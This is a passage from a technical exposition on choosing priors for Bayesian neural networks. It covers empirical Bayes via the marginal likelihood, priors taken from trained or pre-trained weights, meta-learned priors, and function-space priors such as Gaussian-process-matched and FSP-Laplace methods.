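MacKay, in *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992), explains how to choose the variance $\tau^2$ of an isotropic Gaussian prior from the training data, a method he credits to Gull and Skilling. Let $\alpha = 1/\tau^2$ be the prior's precision. If $\alpha$ is very small, the prior spreads its probability over so many functions that it would rarely generate the observed data. If $\alpha$ is very large, the weights are too small to fit the data. The marginal likelihood is highest somewhere in between.

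To find the maximum, let $L(w)$ be the negative log likelihood of the whole training set, and approximate it by a quadratic function of the $k$ weights with curvature $h_i$ along direction $i$. Let $\hat w$ be the MAP estimate for a given $\alpha$. The integral over the weights is then Gaussian and gives

$$\log p(D \mid \alpha) = -L(\hat w) - \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert \hat w\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{\alpha}{h_i+\alpha}.$$

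The last term penalises flexibility. In each direction, it is the logarithm of the ratio of the posterior's standard deviation to the prior's, so a prior much wider than the posterior lowers the marginal likelihood.

Now differentiate with respect to $\alpha$. The estimate $\hat w$ also changes with $\alpha$, but it minimises $L(w) + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$, so that change has no first-order effect. Setting the derivative to zero and multiplying by $2\alpha$ gives

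$$\alpha \lVert \hat w\rVert^2 = \gamma, \qquad \gamma = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{h_i}{h_i+\alpha}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \tau^2 = \frac{\lVert \hat w\rVert^2}{\gamma}.$$

Each direction adds a number between 0 and 1 to $\gamma$, the effective number of parameters. The number is close to 1 if the data determine the weights well in that direction and close to 0 if the prior does. The formula for $\tau^2$ is the usual estimate of a variance, except that it divides by $\gamma$ instead of $k$. In directions that the data don't determine, the weights are close to zero only because of the prior, so they are no evidence about the variance. In practice, one guesses $\alpha$, finds $\hat w$, computes $\gamma$, sets $\alpha = \gamma/\lVert\hat w\rVert^2$, and repeats the last three steps.

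A small example in MacKay's *Hyperparameters* shows why the divisor matters. Someone measures four quantities once each, with a noise standard deviation of 1, and gets 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8. Starting from $\alpha = 1$, the updates give 0.22, 0.135 and 0.126, and settle at 0.124. At that value, the effective number of parameters is 3.6, and the estimates are ±2.8 and ±2.5.

Adding four more quantities that nobody has measured changes neither $\gamma$ nor the estimates, because the added quantities have zero curvature. MacKay compares this with an alternative that first averages over $\alpha$ and then finds the most probable parameters, which in effect divides by $k$. With the unmeasured quantities included, the alternative's precision rises to 79 and its estimates of the measured quantities fall to 0.04. The flat directions of a large network are like the unmeasured quantities. In the earlier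 example with 10 million weights, $\gamma$ can be at most 4.5% of $k$.

MacKay lists several advantages of the method over a validation set. All the data can go into training, the objective is not noisy, and its gradient can be used to set many such constants at once. In one curve-fitting problem, MacKay obtained a plausible range for $\alpha$ of 1.3 to 5.0. The best values on two test sets were more widely scattered, although each test set was more than twice the size of the training set.

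### One precision per layer

The calculation needs the curvature of the loss in every direction, which is out of reach for a large network. Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, made it practical with cheaper approximations. They also gave each layer $l$ its own prior precision $\delta_l$, which suits deep networks because the right scale for the weights depends on a layer's fan-in. Their estimate of the marginal likelihood is the Laplace approximation,

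$$\log p(D) \approx \log p(D \mid \hat w) + \log p(\hat w) - \frac{1}{2}\log\det\!\Big(\frac{H}{2\pi}\Big),$$

where $H$ is the same kind of curvature matrix that explained why single weights keep their prior distribution. One version treats the layers separately and approximates each layer's part of $H$ with two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 3,072 inputs and 1,000 units, these have about 3,072 and 1,000 rows, whereas the full matrix for that layer has 3.1 million. A still cheaper version keeps only the diagonal of $H$.

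In the image experiments, the algorithm alternates between weights and precisions.

1. Set every precision to 1 and train the weights for ten passes through the data, using the current precisions as the penalty.
2. Estimate the marginal likelihood at the current weights.
3. Take 100 gradient steps on the precisions to increase that estimate, then return to training.

If we treat the loss curvature as fixed, setting the gradient for one layer to zero gives MacKay's formula again, with $\gamma$ and $\lVert \hat w\rVert^2$ computed for that layer alone. The Laplace formula assumes the weights are at the MAP estimate, which isn't true mid-training, but the method worked anyway. Immer and colleagues tuned up to about 400 constants in a ResNet this way. They avoided batch normalisation because it conflicts with a Gaussian prior.

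| Data and network | Accuracy with conventional tuning | Marginal likelihood, layer-by-layer curvature | Marginal likelihood, diagonal curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.2% | 98.4% | 97.1% |
| FashionMNIST, fully connected | 88.1% | 89.8% | 85.7% |
| FashionMNIST, convolutional | 91.4% | 92.1% | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 77.4% | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 83.7% | 86.1% | 85.8% |

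Training with layer-by-layer curvature took about twice as long as one ordinary run, enough time for cross-validation to try only two settings. The gains in the table may be partly due to weak baselines, because the conventional results came from earlier work or used published settings. When Immer and colleagues added data augmentation to the ResNet, the conventional network caught up in accuracy, but its probabilities were still less well calibrated.

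They also used the final marginal likelihood to compare architectures. Across about 40 convolutional and residual networks on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, its ranking had a 97% correlation with the ranking by test accuracy. On FashionMNIST the correlation was 69%.

### When the marginal likelihood ranks models badly

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, argue that a high marginal likelihood is often a poor guide to test performance. The marginal likelihood scores the prior, whereas a user wants to know how well the posterior will predict new data. By the rules of probability, the log marginal likelihood is a sum over the training examples in any order:

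$$\log p(D) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(D_i \mid D_1,\dots,D_{i-1}).$$

The log marginal likelihood gives predictions made with almost none of the data the same weight as those made with almost all of it, though only the latter resemble a test. A model that starts badly but learns quickly can therefore have a low marginal likelihood and a posterior that predicts very well.

Lotfi and colleagues give an example in which the model that predicts better has the lower marginal likelihood. The data are 100 noisy points from a sum of waves with nine frequencies. One model uses all nine, and the other uses only the lowest three, so it cannot represent the true function. Both have standard normal priors on the coefficients. After about 50 points, the nine-frequency model predicts the next point better, but its log marginal likelihood on all 100 points is 28.9, compared with 53.8 for the three-frequency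 model. Its marginal likelihood doesn't overtake the simpler model's until there are 297 points. Giving the higher frequencies smaller prior variances, to match how the data were generated, removes this disadvantage.

Lotfi and colleagues found something similar with networks. They trained 25 convolutional and residual architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with fixed prior precisions and estimated the marginal likelihood with the Laplace approximation. On CIFAR-100, the marginal likelihood correlated positively with test accuracy at a precision of 100. At lower precisions the correlation became increasingly negative, although the precision had little effect on accuracy. Tuning one precision per layer, as Immer and colleagues did, restored a clear positive correlation, but with one precision for the whole network the correlation stayed negative among the plain convolutional networks. The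 97% figure therefore depends on how many constants one tunes, and Lotfi and colleagues know of no general rule for choosing how many.

MacKay's 1992 paper on backpropagation networks reports a good correlation between marginal likelihood and generalisation for models "well matched to a problem". According to Lotfi and colleagues, he found only a weak correlation when all the weights shared one prior variance, and a better one when each layer had its own.

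Part of the problem is that the Laplace approximation covers only one peak of the posterior. Lotfi and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which the data depend on $\sin w$ and the prior on $w$ is uniform between $-a$ and $a$. As $a$ grows, the range includes more values of $w$ that fit equally well, so the true marginal likelihood stays roughly constant, but the Laplace estimate counts only one of these values and keeps falling. For exact symmetries, MacKay notes that one can simply multiply the estimate by the number of equivalent peaks. This factor is the same for every prior variance, so it matters only when comparing architectures. Networks also have peaks that are not copies of each other, and nobody knows how many. Arbel and colleagues review these criticisms but still consider the marginal likelihood a reasonable tool for model selection.

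As a partial remedy, Lotfi and colleagues leave out the early terms. Their conditional marginal likelihood is

$$\log p(D_m,\dots,D_n \mid D_1,\dots,D_{m-1}) = \sum_{i=m}^{n}\log p(D_i \mid D_1,\dots,D_{i-1}).$$

The conditional marginal likelihood is the ordinary marginal likelihood of the later examples, with the posterior from the earlier ones as the prior. In the wave problem, conditioning on 85 of the 100 points favoured the nine-frequency model. In the network experiments, the conditional version correlated positively with accuracy at both high and low precisions, although the largest convolutional networks were outliers because their probabilities were poorly calibrated. It also worked better for tuning Gaussian processes whose kernels contain a neural network, mainly when there was little training data.

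The conditional version can still overfit, because optimising it means fitting the later examples. *On Bayesian Model Selection*, a critical ICLR blog post, concludes that the right criterion depends on the context and the modelling goal.

### Copying the statistics of trained weights

Tuning a variance leaves the shape of the prior unchanged. To find a better shape, Fortuin, Ober and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited*, trained ordinary networks without a weight penalty and examined the distribution of the resulting weights. They compared this procedure to one round of expectation maximisation, an algorithm that alternates between inferring the weights under the current prior and fitting a new prior to those weights. In their procedure, a person chooses the new family of priors after looking at the weights.

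The weights of a fully connected network trained on MNIST had heavier tails than a normal distribution, and a Laplace distribution fitted them reasonably well. The weights of a small convolutional network also had heavy tails. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, the tails were heavy in the early layers and close to normal in the later ones. Neighbouring weights within each 3 × 3 filter were correlated in every layer of the ResNet, most strongly in the later layers.

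Statistics of trained weights are a limited guide to choosing a prior. Permutation symmetry hides most structure between channels, because the order of the channels is arbitrary in every trained network. Without weight decay, the trained weights also still partly reflect their random starting values.

Fortuin and colleagues turned the correlations into a Gaussian prior on each filter. The covariance between two weights at distance $d$ is

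$$\operatorname{cov}(w_j, w_{j'}) = e^{-d(j,j')},$$

which gives adjacent weights a correlation of 0.37 and opposite corners 0.06. Like the correlated prior described earlier, this one favours filters that respond more strongly to smooth regions than to fine noise. The response has variance 25 for a uniform patch and 4 for a checkerboard.

They then tested the priors in Bayesian networks, using stochastic-gradient sampling.

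| Network | Effect of heavy-tailed priors | Effect of correlated Gaussian priors |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST and FashionMNIST | better predictions at $T = 1$; cold posterior effect gone or reversed | not among the priors compared |
| Convolutional, MNIST and FashionMNIST | mostly worse than Gaussian; no cold posterior effect | small improvement; cold posterior effect remains |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | worse performance; weaker cold posterior effect | better, mainly at low temperatures; stronger cold posterior effect |

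These results support the suspicion that a bad prior causes the cold posterior effect in fully connected networks, but the ResNet results don't, because the better prior made the effect stronger. Matching the prior to the trained weights doesn't always help either. The convolutional networks had heavy-tailed weights, yet heavy-tailed priors did worse there than Gaussian ones. A distribution can describe individual weights accurately and still miss how they work together. Fortuin and colleagues expect the best prior to depend on both the architecture and the task. In regression, they found little or no benefit from heavy tails.

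### Centring the prior on a trained network

A trained network can also supply the prior mean for each weight. *Specifying Weight Priors in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks with Empirical Bayes* (Krishnan, Subedar and Tickoo, 2019) proposes a method called MOPED, which first trains an ordinary network by maximum likelihood. Each weight's prior is then a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on its trained value. Mean-field variational inference starts from the same values, with a small standard deviation proportional to each weight's size. The table gives the accuracy on validation data.

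| Task and network | Ordinary network | Mean-field inference from a random start | MOPED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising actions in video, ResNet-101 | 85.1% | 2.9% | 86.7% |
| Classifying city sounds, VGGish | 81.7% | 14.3% | 81.9% |
| Detecting diabetic eye disease, VGG | 84.2% | 84.3% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 92.6% | 89.6% | 92.7% |
| MNIST, LeNet | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.5% |

Mean-field inference failed to converge on the video and sound tasks, and MOPED solved that problem. The new prior probably contributed little, because a prior with variance 1 is very wide compared with a weight of, say, 0.05. Moving its centre from 0 to 0.05 changes the log density at that weight by only 0.00125. Starting from trained weights matters much more to an optimiser that would otherwise fail. MOPED changes both the prior and the starting point, so the table can't show how much each contributed.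 A fair test would start from the trained weights but centre the prior on zero.

MOPED improves on the ordinary network by between 0.1 and 1.6 percentage points. Ordinary fine-tuning also starts from trained weights, but it doesn't keep a distribution over them or pull them back towards their old values.

*Pre-Train Your Loss* (2022), by Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, takes the prior from a different task. It approximates the posterior from pre-training by a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and uses a rescaled version as the prior for the new task:

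$$p(w) = \text{Normal}(\mu,\; s\,\Sigma), \qquad \Sigma = \text{diagonal} + \text{low rank}.$$

If both tasks had the same correct weights, $s = 1$ would follow from Bayes' rule. A larger $s$ allows for differences between the tasks. The low-rank part represents a limited number of directions in which the weights vary together.

An example with two weights shows how this differs from fine-tuning. Suppose pre-training ends at $(1, 1)$ and has determined the sum of the weights to within 0.1, but their difference only to within 2. The new task has a single noiseless example, which requires $w_1 = 2$. Fine-tuning changes only $w_1$ and ends at $(2, 1)$, so the sum rises to 3. An independent Gaussian prior of equal variances centred on $(1, 1)$ also makes $(2, 1)$ the most probable weights. With the covariance from pre-training, the most probable weights are about $(2, 0)$. The new example then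 mainly changes the difference, which pre-training left uncertain, and the sum stays close to 2.

*Pre-Train Your Loss* reports that such priors clearly improve performance on the new task, even with only a MAP estimate, and with hardly any extra computation. Bayesian averaging improves the results further, and the networks need fewer labelled examples. Standard fine-tuning can be badly calibrated, sometimes giving the test labels a lower likelihood than a Bayesian network trained from scratch. These results are better evidence for the prior itself than MOPED's, because the comparison is with conventional fine-tuning, which already benefits from a good starting point.

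### Learning a prior from many datasets

Pre-training provides one earlier task. With many related datasets, one can directly investigate which prior would have worked well across them. Rochussen and Fortuin (2026) do this in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* with a model they call the Bayesian neural network process. It is a neural process, a type of model that learns from many datasets how to predict on a new one.

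Learning a prior from data is difficult mainly because every change to the prior changes the posterior for every dataset, and computing so many posteriors from scratch would take too long. In the last layer of a regression network, a Gaussian prior is conjugate, so that layer has an exact posterior once the earlier weights are fixed. The method builds on this result. Hidden layers have no observed targets, so a second network, the inference network, generates targets for them.

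1. For each example, the inference network for the first layer takes in the input and label, and outputs a pseudo-target and a noise level for each hidden unit.
2. Linear regression on the pseudo-targets gives a Gaussian posterior over each unit's incoming weights.
3. The method draws weights from this posterior and uses them to compute the layer's outputs, which become the inputs to the next regression.
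4. This continues up to the last layer, which uses the real labels. The result is a complete network drawn from the approximate posterior.

If a unit's incoming weights have prior mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the regression in step 2 gives

$$S^{-1} = \Sigma^{-1} + \Phi^\top \Lambda\,\Phi, \qquad m = S\,\big(\Sigma^{-1}\mu + \Phi^\top \Lambda\, t\big).$$

Here $m$ and $S$ are the posterior mean and covariance, $\Phi$ holds the inputs to the layer, $t$ holds the pseudo-targets, and $\Lambda$ holds their precisions. If a single weight has a standard normal prior and there are two examples, with inputs 1 and 2, pseudo-targets 0.5 and 1.2, and precisions 4 and 1, then the posterior precision is $1 + 4 + 4 = 9$. The posterior mean is $(4 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 1.2)/9$, or about 0.49.

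To learn the prior, Rochussen and Fortuin split each dataset into a context set, which the model conditions on, and a target set, which it has to predict. They adjust the inference networks and every $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ by gradient ascent on

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Big[\log q\big(\text{targets}_j \mid \text{context}_j\big) + \text{ELBO}\big(\text{context}_j\big)\Big],$$

where $J$ is the number of datasets and $q$ is the approximate predictive distribution. The ELBO is a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood, and including it encourages accurate posteriors as well as good predictions.

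Each unit has its own mean and covariance, which avoids a problem that symmetry creates for human experts. The engineer who expected some unit to respond to whiskers could not say which one. Training can assign that role to any unit, such as unit 12, because numbering the units differently would give an equally good prior.

Rochussen and Fortuin trained the model on collections of sawtooth functions, step functions and synthetic heart signals (ECGs), among others. Functions drawn from the learned priors looked almost the same as the real ones. For MNIST, they treated each image as a dataset that maps pixel positions to brightness, and used a version of the model with attention layers. Many images drawn from the prior were recognisable digits. All these priors were Gaussian, so a Gaussian prior over weights can express detailed knowledge about functions. Similarity was judged by eye, but networks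 with weights drawn from an isotropic Gaussian would be very unlikely to produce a heart signal by chance.

Rochussen and Fortuin used learned priors to test whether the inference method still matters when the prior is good. They compared six methods, including mean-field inference, Hamiltonian sampling and stochastic-gradient sampling, on three kinds of artificial function and on European rainfall. The rainfall task was to predict precipitation in a region around Switzerland without observations from inside the country, so the prior strongly influenced the predictions there. The learned prior nearly always gave better predictions than the standard one, but large differences between the inference methods remained.

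A prior learned from too few datasets can overfit. In one test, the model learned from only two datasets, one on male abalone and one on female abalone, and had to predict the age of infant abalone. The version that learned 80% of the prior's settings and left the rest at standard values did best, while the version that learned all of them overfitted. In another test, with ten groups of cells, learning half the settings worked best.

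To learn a prior for the image classifier, someone would first have to find other suitable datasets. Its 50,000 labelled photographs are only one dataset, and Rochussen and Fortuin say that finding a good prior "remains unsolved for the single-dataset case". Their inference method also scales poorly with the width of the network, so they leave larger applications to future work.

### Using the data twice

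Bayes' rule treats the prior and the likelihood as separate sources of information, so a prior taken from the same data counts the data twice. In the earlier example of a least-squares slope of 2 with a standard error of 0.5, a normal prior centred on zero gave an estimate of 1.6 with a posterior standard deviation of 0.45. Centring the prior on 2 instead gives an estimate of 2 with the same standard deviation. This posterior is narrower than the data alone would justify, because the prior acts as an extra measurement that agrees exactly with the data. MOPED centres every weight's prior on an estimate from the data in this way when it trains the first network on the same data.

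MacKay writes that he had a similar objection when he first heard of choosing $\alpha$ by marginal likelihood. His answer is that the real prior is a mixture over all values of $\alpha$, fixed in advance:

$$p(w) = \int p(w \mid \alpha)\,p(\alpha)\,d\alpha.$$

A proper Bayesian analysis would average over the posterior for $\alpha$, but using only the best value is a good approximation if the data determine $\alpha$ well. MacKay shows that, under suitable conditions, the posterior standard deviation of $\log\alpha$ is about $\sqrt{2/\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is the number of well-determined parameters. With $\gamma = 3$ this is 0.8, so $\alpha$ is uncertain by a factor of about two, which he says is often accurate enough for prediction. With $\gamma = 10{,}000$ the uncertainty is 1.4%.

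This defence applies to one precision for a whole network, and probably to one per layer, but not to a separate precision for every weight. If each weight has its own precision, the corresponding $\gamma$ is at most 1, so the data never determine that precision well. In the extreme case, one could propose a prior under which the observed dataset was certain to occur. MacKay discusses this example, which E. T. Jaynes called the "Sure Thing" hypothesis, and replies that it is one of an immense number of similar hypotheses, one for each possible dataset, so each deserves a tiny prior probability. This is correct, but maximising the marginal likelihood alone leaves those prior probabilities out.

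Fortuin and colleagues acknowledge some risk of overfitting but argue that Bayesian networks usually underfit, and that their method takes only the general shape of the prior from trained weights, not its exact settings. Priors learned from separate tasks or datasets avoid the objection, provided that none of the new data were in the earlier sets. Splitting one dataset also works if the first part determines the prior and only the second part enters the likelihood.

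Generalisation bounds can measure how much choosing a prior after seeing the data weakens a guarantee on test loss. PAC-Bayes bounds limit the average test loss of networks drawn from a posterior, using their training loss and the divergence between posterior and prior. The prior must be fixed before seeing the data. Lotfi and colleagues explain that choosing among $K$ candidate priors adds $\log K$ to the divergence, and that tuning a continuous setting means searching infinitely many candidates, which removes the guarantee.

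Rounding the settings would make $K$ finite. If each of 400 precisions could take one of 100 values, $\log K$ would be about 1,840, or 0.04 per image for 50,000 training images. If the centres of a million weights were each chosen from 100 values, $\log K$ would be about 4.6 million, or 92 per image. For comparison, a classifier that gives ten classes equal probability has a loss of only 2.3 per image.

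## Can the prior be placed on functions instead of weights?

Researchers can state a prior over functions directly. This works best when they know something about the function, such as how smooth it is or how often it repeats. It is still unclear what such a prior should be for image classifiers.

### What people know about functions

Someone who predicts the carbon dioxide level in the air from the date can't say what any weight in a network should be, but does know that the level follows a yearly cycle and otherwise drifts slowly. A Gaussian process can express both beliefs through its kernel, which gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel,

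$$k(x,x') = \alpha^2 \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{l^2}\Big).$$

The amplitude $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the function's value at any input, and the lengthscale $l$ determines how quickly the function varies. Values at inputs one lengthscale apart have a correlation of 0.37, and at two lengthscales it is 0.02. A periodic kernel has the form

$$k(x,x') = \alpha^2 \exp\!\Big(-\frac{2\sin^2(\pi|x-x'|/p)}{l^2}\Big).$$

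With a period $p$ of 12 months and $l = 1$, values a year apart have a correlation of 1, and values half a year apart have a correlation of 0.14. The sum of the two kernels describes functions with a repeating pattern and a drift.

Exact prediction with the Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training examples. Researchers have therefore tried to give networks the same prior, either by tuning a prior over the weights or by putting the function prior into the training objective.

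### Tuning a weight prior to match a Gaussian process

In 2017, Flam-Shepherd and colleagues proposed adjusting a network's weight prior until the functions it generates resemble draws from a chosen Gaussian process. They measured the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{nn}}\Vert p_{\text{gp}}) = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{nn}}\big[\log p_{\text{gp}}(f)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{nn}}\big[\log p_{\text{nn}}(f)\big].$$

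Sampled functions are enough to estimate the first term. The second needs the probability density of the network's function values, which is intractable. Leaving out the second term is dangerous, because the first term alone is smallest when every draw from the network is the Gaussian process's single most probable function. Flam-Shepherd and colleagues in effect minimised the first term and stopped the optimisation early.

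Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, replaced the divergence with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which one has to move the values of one distribution to turn it into the other. For two normal distributions with mean zero and standard deviations of 1 and 2, it is 0.80. The distance also equals

$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{gp}}[\phi(f)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{nn}}[\phi(f)],$$

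where $\phi$ ranges over functions whose output never changes faster than their input. Both terms are averages, so samples are all one needs. The algorithm repeats four steps.

1. Choose a set of inputs, some from the training data and often some at random.
2. Draw functions from the Gaussian process and from networks with the current weight prior, and record their values at those inputs.
3. Train a small second network as $\phi$, so that it scores the Gaussian process's functions as far above the others as the limit on its slope allows.
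4. Take one gradient step on the settings of the weight prior to narrow the gap.

The amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of chosen inputs but doesn't depend directly on the size of the dataset. In the simplest version, the only settings are two variances per layer, one for weights and one for biases. A hierarchical version makes these variances random and tunes their distributions. Tran and colleagues then sampled the posterior with a stochastic-gradient method. The table gives their test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for three convolutional networks, without data augmentation.

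| Method | LeNet-5 | ResNet-20 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Gaussian prior | 74.7% | 85.3% | 81.5% |
| Fixed Gaussian prior, cold posterior | 74.1% | 87.7% | 82.3% |
| Gaussian prior, tuned | 75.2% | 86.9% | 83.3% |
| Fixed hierarchical prior | 75.2% | 87.3% | 86.0% |
| Hierarchical prior, tuned | 76.5% | 88.2% | 87.0% |
| Deep ensemble of five | 71.1% | 87.8% | 82.0% |

The tuned hierarchical prior did best throughout. In the two larger networks, however, most of its advantage over the fixed Gaussian came from making the variances random, which requires no Gaussian process. Tuning added about one percentage point. Tuning helped more clearly in regression, where the tuned priors gave the best results on most of the standard datasets.

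Matsubara and colleagues construct a matching weight prior by formula instead of by search. Their ridgelet prior guarantees that the network's functions converge to the desired Gaussian process. Alberts and Bilionis (2026), in *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels*, point out two obstacles to using it in large networks. Evaluating the prior takes time proportional to the cube of each layer's width, and the error bound contains a term $D^{-1/d}$, where $D$ is the number of points in a numerical integration and $d$ is the number of inputs. Halving that term takes $2^d$ times as many points, which is 1,024 times as many with ten inputs and infeasible with 3,072 pixel values.

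### Putting the function prior into the objective

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, dispensed with the weight prior. They still describe the approximate posterior by an independent Gaussian for each weight, but they compare the resulting distribution over functions, $q$, with a function prior $p$. They maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D \mid f)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p).$$

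"Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks" proves that the divergence between two distributions over functions equals the largest divergence between their function values at any finite set of inputs. Searching for the inputs that maximize this divergence worked badly, because the search tended to pick points close to the training data, and then nothing made the network follow the prior elsewhere. The method therefore draws inputs at random, some from the training set and some from the region where the network will make predictions.

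In one demonstration, Sun and colleagues trained a network on 20 noisy points from a sine wave. With a periodic kernel in the prior, the network continued the wave beyond the data, although nothing in a ReLU network is periodic. Ordinary mean-field inference with a Gaussian weight prior couldn't fit the training points. The method needs only samples from the prior, so the prior doesn't have to be a Gaussian process, and they also used distributions over piecewise constant functions.

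On small regression datasets, Sun and colleagues' method usually had lower test error than mean-field inference over weights, for example 0.61 against 1.17 on yacht resistance, though it did slightly worse on wine quality. They chose the kernel settings by maximising the marginal likelihood on the training data, so the priors were partly empirical. They also gave the divergence more weight than it has under Bayes' rule, to control overfitting.

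### The infinite divergence

*Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* (Burt, Ober and colleagues, 2020) showed that if the prior is a Gaussian process with an ordinary kernel such as the RBF, the divergence in this objective is infinite for every distribution over the network's weights. The objective is then minus infinity everywhere, so it cannot be used to choose between approximations.

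A model with one weight, $f(x) = bx$, shows why. Its values at the inputs 1 and 2 are $b$ and $2b$, so the pair lies on a single line whatever the distribution of $b$. An RBF Gaussian process spreads its probability over the whole plane and gives that line probability zero. The divergence is infinite whenever $q$ gives positive probability to a set that has probability zero under $p$. With $k$ weights, the values at $k+1$ inputs lie on a surface of at most $k$ dimensions, which has no volume in a space of $k+1$ dimensions, so the same argument applies. The proof covers deep networks with ReLU, tanh or sigmoid units. The divergence can also be infinite between two networks, as Burt and colleagues prove for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and different widths.

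The result is compatible with networks approximating Gaussian processes well, because a distribution on a surface can pass very close to every likely set of values and still have an infinite divergence. In the one-weight model with a normal $b$, adding independent noise to the two function values makes the divergence finite. However, the divergence rises by about 2.3 each time the standard deviation of the noise falls tenfold, so its value depends on an arbitrary noise level.

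Sun and colleagues had noted that the divergence might be infinite. They kept it finite by using a limited number of inputs, and added noise to the function values for numerical stability. But using a limited set of inputs underestimates the divergence and so penalises departures from the prior too little. Burt and colleagues tested such approximations on Bayesian linear regression, where the exact posterior is known, and all of them overfitted to some extent.

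Later methods avoid the infinity in several ways. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same architecture for the prior and the posterior, so the divergence between the functions is finite whenever the divergence between the weights is. The drawback is that the function prior again comes from a distribution over weights. *Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference* (Cinquin and Bamler, 2024) keeps the Gaussian process and replaces the divergence with a regularised version that stays finite. The Wasserstein distance also avoids the infinity, because it measures how far the values have to move and not whether the two distributions overlap.

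### Penalising one function at a time

Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues (2024), in *FSP-Laplace*, avoid comparing distributions during training. They train a single network to minimise

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p\big(y_i \mid f(x_i,w)\big) + \frac{1}{2}\lVert f(\cdot,w) - \mu\rVert_k^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the prior mean function and the norm measures how far a function departs from what the kernel $k$ makes likely. The norm has no general formula for a network, so they estimate it from the function values $\mathbf f$ and prior means $\mathbf m$ at a set of context points:

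$$\lVert f-\mu\rVert_k^2 \approx (\mathbf f - \mathbf m)^\top K^{-1}(\mathbf f - \mathbf m).$$

$K$ holds the kernel values between the context points. Suppose there are two such points, and the function values there have prior mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9. If the network outputs 1 at both, the penalty (half the squared norm) is 0.53. If it outputs 1 and −1, the penalty is 10. The kernel thus penalises sharp changes between neighbouring inputs without anyone having to specify which weights would cause them.

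Each training step uses a fresh random set of context points. After training, Cinquin and colleagues replace the network with its linear approximation at the trained weights. This makes the penalty quadratic in the weights, so it acts as a Gaussian prior on them, with a covariance that comes from the kernel. A Laplace approximation then gives the uncertainty, using far more context points than the training steps do. They avoid forming the large matrices, so the method can handle large networks.

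A Gaussian process has no ordinary density over functions, so "the most probable function" has to be defined by comparing the probabilities of ever smaller neighbourhoods around functions. Cinquin and colleagues conjecture that their trained network is a mode in this sense, but do not prove it.

They tested the method on two scientific problems. The first was forecasting carbon dioxide levels at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, with a kernel that experts had designed for this series. The second was inferring currents in the Gulf of Mexico from the movements of drifting buoys, using known physical properties of ocean flow. The table gives the mean squared error.

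| Method | Carbon dioxide | Ocean currents |
|---|---|---|
| FSP-Laplace | 8.9 | 0.0169 |
| Sun and colleagues' method | 38.4 | 0.0184 |
| Laplace approximation with isotropic Gaussian prior | 28.3 | 0.0320 |
| Gaussian process | 35.7 | 0.0131 |

FSP-Laplace clearly beat the Gaussian weight prior on both the carbon dioxide and ocean current data. On carbon dioxide, it also had a much lower error than the Gaussian process with the same kernel, though the networks had the advantage of periodic input features. The Gaussian process gave better predictive probabilities on that data because all the networks underestimated the noise. On ocean currents, the Gaussian process had the lowest error and FSP-Laplace had the best predictive probabilities.

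### From a kernel to a density over weights

Alberts and Bilionis turn the same kind of penalty into a weight prior. For a Gaussian process with mean zero, their Mercer prior is

$$p(w) \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{n}\frac{c_n(w)^2}{\lambda_n}\Big).$$

The sum breaks the network's function into basic shapes (the kernel's eigenfunctions). The coefficient $c_n(w)$ is the amount of shape $n$ in the function, and $\lambda_n$ is the variance the Gaussian process gives to that amount. The sum therefore heavily penalizes wiggly shapes with a small $\lambda_n$. A stochastic-gradient sampler can use random estimates of the sum, and the computation grows only linearly with the number of weights. For Brownian motion, a very rough random function, Alberts and Bilionis report numerical evidence that the network's draws converge to the target as the network widens.

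The formula has a weakness, which the two-weight network $f(x) = w_1w_2x$ makes visible. If the target is a standard normal slope, the prior density is proportional to $\exp(-(w_1w_2)^2/2)$. It is constant along every hyperbola of equal slope, and its integral is infinite, as it was for the flat prior. Cinquin and colleagues mention this danger as their reason for linearising the network first. Restricting both weights to between −10 and 10 makes the integral finite, but the slope's density is then proportional to

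$$e^{-b^2/2}\,\ln\frac{100}{|b|}.$$

The logarithm is 4.6 at a slope of 1 and 9.2 at a slope of 0.01, so the prior favours small slopes more than the target does. The logarithm appears because different slopes correspond to different amounts of weight space, and rewriting a density over functions as a density over weights requires a correction for this.

### The most probable function

Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?*, examine the same correction in MAP estimation, which depends on the coordinates. They keep an ordinary weight prior but look for the function that is most probable under it, by maximising

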